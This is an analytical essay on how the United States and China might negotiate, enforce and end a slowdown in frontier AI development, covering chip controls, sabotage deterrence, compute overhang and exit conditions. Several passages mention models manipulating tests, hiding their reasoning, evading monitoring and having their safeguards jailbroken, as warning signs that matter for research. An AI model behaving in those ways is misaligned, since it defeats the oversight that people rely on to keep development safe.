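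In a 2025 trade dispute, Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and imposed tariffs of more than 100%. China responded by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, and three months later Washington allowed H20 sales again, according to The Japan Times (2025). One contribution to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that Washington's policy of pausing tariffs for 90 days was losing credibility as leverage. If Washington used similar pressure over AI safety, Beijing would probably expect it to back down again unless something had changed, such as the United States finding another source of minerals. Washington could also start with a small restriction, say exactly what would end it, and persuade allies not to take over the lost trade.

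Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest. Her column notes that a social media account linked to Chinese state television has warned that such talks could be another attempt at containment, and a threat of throttling would seem to confirm that warning. Governments can exchange incident reports without discussing tariffs, but keeping trade out of negotiations over a binding slowdown would be much harder, because the slowdown would change which country's companies were ahead.

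### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Wagman thinks Washington and Beijing should agree on a set of warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appeared, rather than try to negotiate how fast AI may advance. Her examples include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. The two countries would not need to agree about censorship or military policy, because neither benefits from losing control of an AI system.

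A government that considers the danger remote might find a slowdown triggered by warning signs easier to accept than an immediate one, since it would not expect the slowdown to happen. But it might change its mind once the slowdown began. The United States and China would also have to agree on whose development stops. American companies are ahead, so they would probably show the warning signs first. If both countries then had to stop, China would be stuck in second place. If only the country that showed the signs had to stop, China could catch up, and the United States would be unlikely to agree to that.

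Some of the signs that would trigger a slowdown may already be present. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, for example, so negotiators would need to set a threshold that companies had not yet passed. They would also have to make the slowdown automatic. If both governments had to approve it, as they would most decisions under MIRI's draft treaty, either could refuse and keep its own companies running.

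Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. A listing makes banks and investors more cautious about a country, and economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that it reduces the money flowing in by 7.6% of GDP on average. A similar list could pressure a small country that let illegal AI laboratories rent chips. But the task force has never put the United States or China on the list, so the precedent is little help with either.

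### Chip controls as protection and as a bargaining tool

Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports to protect the country's lead while its companies slow down. Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for a slowdown that inspectors could check. The two uses conflict, because Washington can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to give up the protection they provide.

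Even the possibility of a trade can weaken the controls. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that this prospect gives allies less reason to cooperate and encourages companies to keep up their business in China in case the rules loosen. According to Lawfare, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

The United States gave away some of its leverage in December 2025, when Trump decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he did not seem to have received anything in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the shift in American policy to fear of disrupted trade.

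The controls have since become stricter. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricts the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, requires licences for exports to five countries where smuggling is a high risk, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On 23 November the department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, which investigators suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, cites reports that the department had delayed this listing for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Bessent and others. These reports give Beijing some reason to doubt that Washington would enforce a trade penalty promptly.

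Rhodium Group, a research firm, compares two possible policies. In one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The table shows Rhodium's estimates of how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

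| | Peak or level in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures suggest that the controls could soon be worth less in a negotiation. If Chinese factories do badly, moving from strict enforcement to renting would cut the American advantage in 2030 from 17 times to 5 times, a large concession to Beijing. If the factories do well, the same move would cut it only from 5 times to 3 times. Washington can't know which will happen, so it has a reason to negotiate early. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between strict enforcement and renting is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

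Rented chips would be better than sold ones as a reward for joining an agreement. If China broke the rules, an American provider could cut off Chinese customers within hours, while chips China had bought would keep working for years. Beijing would know this and might prefer to wait for Huawei's chips.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a compromise in which the United States keeps a fixed advantage by tying the quality of the chips it exports to the best that China makes. American chipmakers would recover some sales. But Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a permanent American advantage, so the compromise would probably work better as a trade policy than as a route to a slowdown.

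### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the much more dangerous threat that states will try to disable a rival's AI project. If one country is about to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will try to stop it. A government that expects this has a reason not to start. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that states will break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

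The paper also suggests ways to make the standoff less volatile. Governments would tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, avoid fortifying data centres, and build them far from cities. They could use inspections to show that a data centre was only serving ordinary customers.

Critics doubt that governments could agree on when to act. The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI research done by large numbers of AI systems without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line leaves almost no time to respond, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* says threats would persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

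In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can still deter. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is imperfect because a national blackout would be obvious, while a company can automate more of its research without outsiders knowing.

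MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it. A rival might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to stop a determined government, which would make the risk of war much greater. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND research centre, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Each government would also watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports them on this, since it expects racing states to consider sabotage and military attacks. But a public policy of sabotage could make a government quicker to attack on poor evidence.

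Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each make its own data centres harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM requires the opposite, because a threat to disable data centres deters little if they can survive an attack. Mazarr's approach is safer if AI advances in many small steps, as he expects. If one country could suddenly gain a decisive lead, well-protected data centres would leave the others with no way to stop it.

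Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that such threats or attacks would delay American development by at least six months. He puts the chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%, the chance that it then acts at 60%, and the chance that the United States then backs down at 60%:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The numbers are personal judgements. Even if they are right, a one-in-four chance of a delay is a poor substitute for an agreement, especially when the other outcomes include a war between nuclear powers.

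### What the Montreal Protocol threatened and paid

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined trade threats with generous terms for reluctant countries. Members had to stop importing CFCs, the main chemicals, from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

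Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 members created a fund to help these countries pay for the change. It had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol. It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the trade threat, because the money arrived at about the same time.

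Trade limits could work on most countries in an AI agreement too, because so few companies make advanced chips. They would work less well on China, which already faces many of them. The CFC industry was also small compared with the AI industry, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. A country that gave up more capable AI would have no equivalent, though members could offer it access to existing models, or computing power for uses such as medical research.

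A later deadline for China might answer its objection to being locked into second place. The United States would stop first, and China could continue until it reached the same level. If China is 6 to 12 months behind, the delay would be far shorter than the protocol's ten years. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and inspectors would need a reliable way to tell when China had caught up.

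Countries can also take years to discover cheating under the protocol. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise after 2012, but scientists did not report this until 2018. A study the following year traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell without any trade penalty from the other members. The ozone layer could recover from a six-year delay, but an AI developer might gain a dangerous lead within months.

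### Penalties that governments would be willing to use

A severe penalty deters nobody if governments are afraid to impose it. In the earlier example of two countries that disagreed about the risk, cheating had to cost Washington at least 26 points. If inspectors had an even chance of discovering a violation and the parties punished nine out of ten that they found, the penalty would have to be

26 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 58 points.

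If they punished only one in ten, it would have to be 520. Military strikes on a nuclear power and most attacks on its data centres belong in this second group. MIRI notes that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

Penalties that affect only AI are easier to impose and reverse than broad trade restrictions. If a country refused an inspection, the others could suspend its chip deliveries and rented computing power until it let the inspectors in. If it trained a model in secret, they could require it to switch off a declared cluster several times as large as the one it had used. Broad trade restrictions would make sense only if the violation continued after these steps. The others could also resume their own training, which is the most credible threat but would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

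China would also need a way to punish American violations. It already has one, since it can restrict its mineral exports, as the 2025 trade clash showed. If the agreement listed both sides' penalties in advance, each government would know what penalties a violation would bring, and neither could easily mistake a penalty for the start of a wider trade war.

Some states violate agreements because they are unable to comply, and help may then work better than punishment. In the 1990s Russia could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which ended production in 2000. Money would not deter a government that was cheating to win the AI race, but it could help a poorer country whose officials could not find or control all of its data centres.

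## How a slowdown ends and what happens afterwards

Even an agreement that every party keeps must end one day, unless the parties want to give up more capable AI for good. How it ends matters because chips and training methods can accumulate under a limit, a build-up that researchers call an overhang. If the limit disappears, developers can use all these chips and methods at once, and AI could improve within weeks by as much as it otherwise would have over years.

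### How large a jump two years could store up

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years while factories keep adding chips at that rate. The stock of chips will then be

2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 6.8 times

as large as at the start. A run the size of Grok 4's takes 100,000 H100s about five months. A company whose cluster had grown with the world's stock could repeat it in three weeks. If training methods had also become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, the company could reach the same capability in two or three days. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the assumption that methods would keep improving, since it finds that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress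 dramatically.

The example may overstate the growth in chips, because companies that can't train larger models might order fewer. But they would still need chips to serve customers, and they could switch those chips to training once the limit ended.

The jump in AI development after a limit ends would probably not take AI beyond where it would have been without the limit. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so two years without a limit would have brought a 25-fold increase. The jump is dangerous because developers would advance so quickly that they would skip the intermediate models, whose faults might have warned them about later ones.

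Extra chips would also speed up automated AI research. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses an estimate that ten times as much compute makes this research about five times as fast. With 6.8 times as much, a year of progress would take about three months. In Gan's model, extra chips help less, and the same year would take about four and a half months.

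A longer slowdown would create a far larger overhang. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement broke down, a year of progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt such rapid progress.

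How much harm the overhang does depends on what would have happened without the slowdown. Someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in catastrophe should expect a faster one to add little risk. The overhang does the most harm if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept progress gradual.

### Ways to make the jump smaller

Governments could limit chip production as well as training. Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could easily allow more chips later, whereas owners would strongly resist destroying chips they had already bought. But better software can leak to hidden projects. It might also produce models that reason in internal numbers instead of words and are therefore harder to monitor than larger models that write out their reasoning.

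Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing models. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would also be worth much more to a cheater if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

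Raising the compute threshold in steps would avoid a single large jump, but the steps have to outpace the growth in chips. Suppose that after the two-year freeze, governments raise the limit threefold each year while the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold. The time needed to use up the overhang is

ln(6.8) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 13 years.

If governments raise the compute limit fivefold a year, closing the gap between the limit and what the stock of chips could support takes about three years. If they stop the stock from growing, threefold annual increases close it in less than two. Governments would also have to account for better training methods, because three times the compute with methods three times as efficient is equivalent to nine times the compute. A gradual schedule restrains only the parties that follow it, since the chips needed to skip ahead already exist.

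Some people might accept a jump in capabilities after a pause in return for better safety methods. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that an early pause could reduce the risk slightly even if researchers learned nothing from it, because a company with more chips would spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it.

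This result assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. People who worry about an overhang doubt this assumption. If rapid advances are more dangerous, the jump in capability when the slowdown ends could cancel the benefit.

A company could also use the extra chips to make development safer. Compute quadruples each year in Gan's scenario, so a company that resumes a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It can give the rest to safety research and customers. But in a race, it would be under pressure to use all its chips to go faster.

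### An orderly end and a sudden collapse

If the slowdown ends in an orderly way, inspectors stay in place while the limits rise in steps. Each government can see how many chips its rival is using for training, and both can stop at the current step if a new model behaves badly. If the agreement collapses, each government has to guess what its rival is doing, knowing that the rival has a large stock of chips and may have spent months preparing in secret.

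In Gan's simulations of a two-year mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on what happens afterwards. It is 7% if the danger ends for both countries once one of them builds AI that surpasses human scientists, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's systems. It rises to 79% if the other country goes on to build equally capable AI with weaker safety methods. Sharing safety methods before the pause ends could therefore be very valuable, even between rivals.

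Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, or 12% over two years. A longer agreement is more likely to fail at some point, and it leaves a larger overhang if it does.

To deter cheating, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival country.

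Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. The American project might already have copied its models elsewhere, so China would suffer an enormous loss and could still be behind. Even a few days of hesitation might be too long if the overhang allowed a year's progress in that time.

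*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents settle it by bargaining and threatening each other. One of Plan A's authors replied that handling such cases one at a time would still be a big improvement on the present. That may be true, but governments would be more willing to put their data centres at a rival's mercy if they knew how they would resolve ordinary disagreements.

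A collapse could also leave the parties in very different positions from when they joined. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in chips and have access to published American methods. Forethought thinks this would make China much more likely to win a race that followed. American leaders who foresaw this might refuse to join, or leave while they were still ahead.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

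Most proposals for a slowdown cover the limits in much more detail than the conditions for lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) surveys the possible conditions. In its scenario, NATO's members and China agree to cap training compute. No party can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation.

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties contains a test for whether it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a state may leave. The START treaty, for example, had a term of 15 years but let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave a treaty that limited defences against long-range missiles. North Korea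 invoked one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

The paper proposes four properties that a good condition should have, listed here from most to least important:

- **Accuracy:** It reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Sovereignty:** It leaves a state some way out if its view of the danger changes.
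- **Verifiability:** All the parties can tell whether developers have met it.
- **Precedent:** Similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's ratings of each option on the three most important properties.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | Low | High |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
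| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions set later by a new body | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Of the possible conditions for ending a slowdown, only progress in safety and preparedness rates high for accuracy, and nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge, but they might weigh the dangers differently from the council. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Incidents are easier to count, but a few years without incidents from permitted models would be weak evidence about the stronger models that followed. Someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could also cause an incident on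 purpose. A fixed date is the clearest option, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave sooner after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first promised to do research and agreed on binding limits two years later. In Finke's version, the limits would apply from the start and only the conditions for relaxing them would come later.

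This would let negotiators reach an agreement without first defining safe AI. But a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. If the chip stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large after five years and 800 times as large after seven, so the plan also needs a limit on chips.

The notice period may also be too short. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. But a member that left with its data centres already full of chips would not need to build anything.

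### Ending too early or never ending

If an agreement ends too early, AI capabilities will jump before the safety methods to handle them are ready, and nobody may be able to undo the result. To guard against this, Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a long record of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to take development forward. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. With so many conditions, somebody could always argue that one had not been met.

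If the agreement never ends, people lose whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Finke warns that some actors might try to keep the limits even after safe development became possible. MIRI would permit more kinds of AI as researchers came to understand them better, so that people would lose less during a long halt.

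The renewal rule largely determines whether a slowdown is more likely to end too early or last too long. Either the US or China could end an agreement that expires unless both renew it, and either could indefinitely prolong one that continues until both agree to lift it. They could instead let the limit rise by a small, fixed step each year unless evaluators found specified warning signs, such as models that evade monitoring. Neither government could then end or prolong the limits simply by withholding its consent, though they would have to agree on the warning signs and trust the evaluators.

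### What the time would buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would now help greatly. He compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

Safety researchers need capable models to study. A method that controls a weak model may fail on one that can recognise a test or hide its reasoning, and researchers can't observe such behaviour until a model is capable of it. But a halt would still leave them today's best models to study, so the need for more capable ones is a stronger argument against a halt lasting decades than against one lasting a year or two.

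Lifland and colleagues think the time gained from a slowdown is more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with the research. Waiting is risky, because developers might pass the most dangerous point before governments act.

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, that full-speed development might carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that strict regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan uses these guesses to calculate how productive the research would have to be, so Gan's figures are not independent of theirs.

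Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate programming. It allows 30 months before AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything, 12 more than at full speed. To keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month, which is still very high, safety research must by then have reduced the danger 57-fold. That means halving it

log₂(57) ≈ 5.8 times.

If companies used all their compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, the task would take 34 months, and the extra year would not be enough. If the research achieved nothing, a slowdown could increase the risk, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. In that case, the scenario's rule that reserves most compute for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

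There is little evidence that safety research is keeping pace. Finke describes a 2025 test of safeguards against misuse, in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The safeguards were a significant advance, but the original test made them look stronger than they were. The attack on Hugging Face is further evidence that developers' control over their models has fallen behind what the models can do.

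Extra time will not help much unless companies spend it on safety research. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring them to use a minimum share of their compute for this research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that secretly used this compute to make its models more capable would also help its competitors. However, too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would be reluctant to experiment on their best models if this meant revealing how those models worked.

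The best evidence that researchers had used the time well would be safety methods that kept working on stronger models. Before each rise in the limit, researchers could publish predictions about the next model, such as how often it would deceive users or attack systems outside its task. Independent evaluators could then test the model against those predictions. Accurate predictions over several steps would be a good reason to keep raising the limit, and a model that behaved much worse than predicted would be a good reason to stop. Evaluators could also check how long determined attackers took to defeat a model's safeguards, and how much of its behaviour researchers could explain from its internal workings. The number of safety papers would be much weaker evidence, since researchers can publish more of them without making any model safer.
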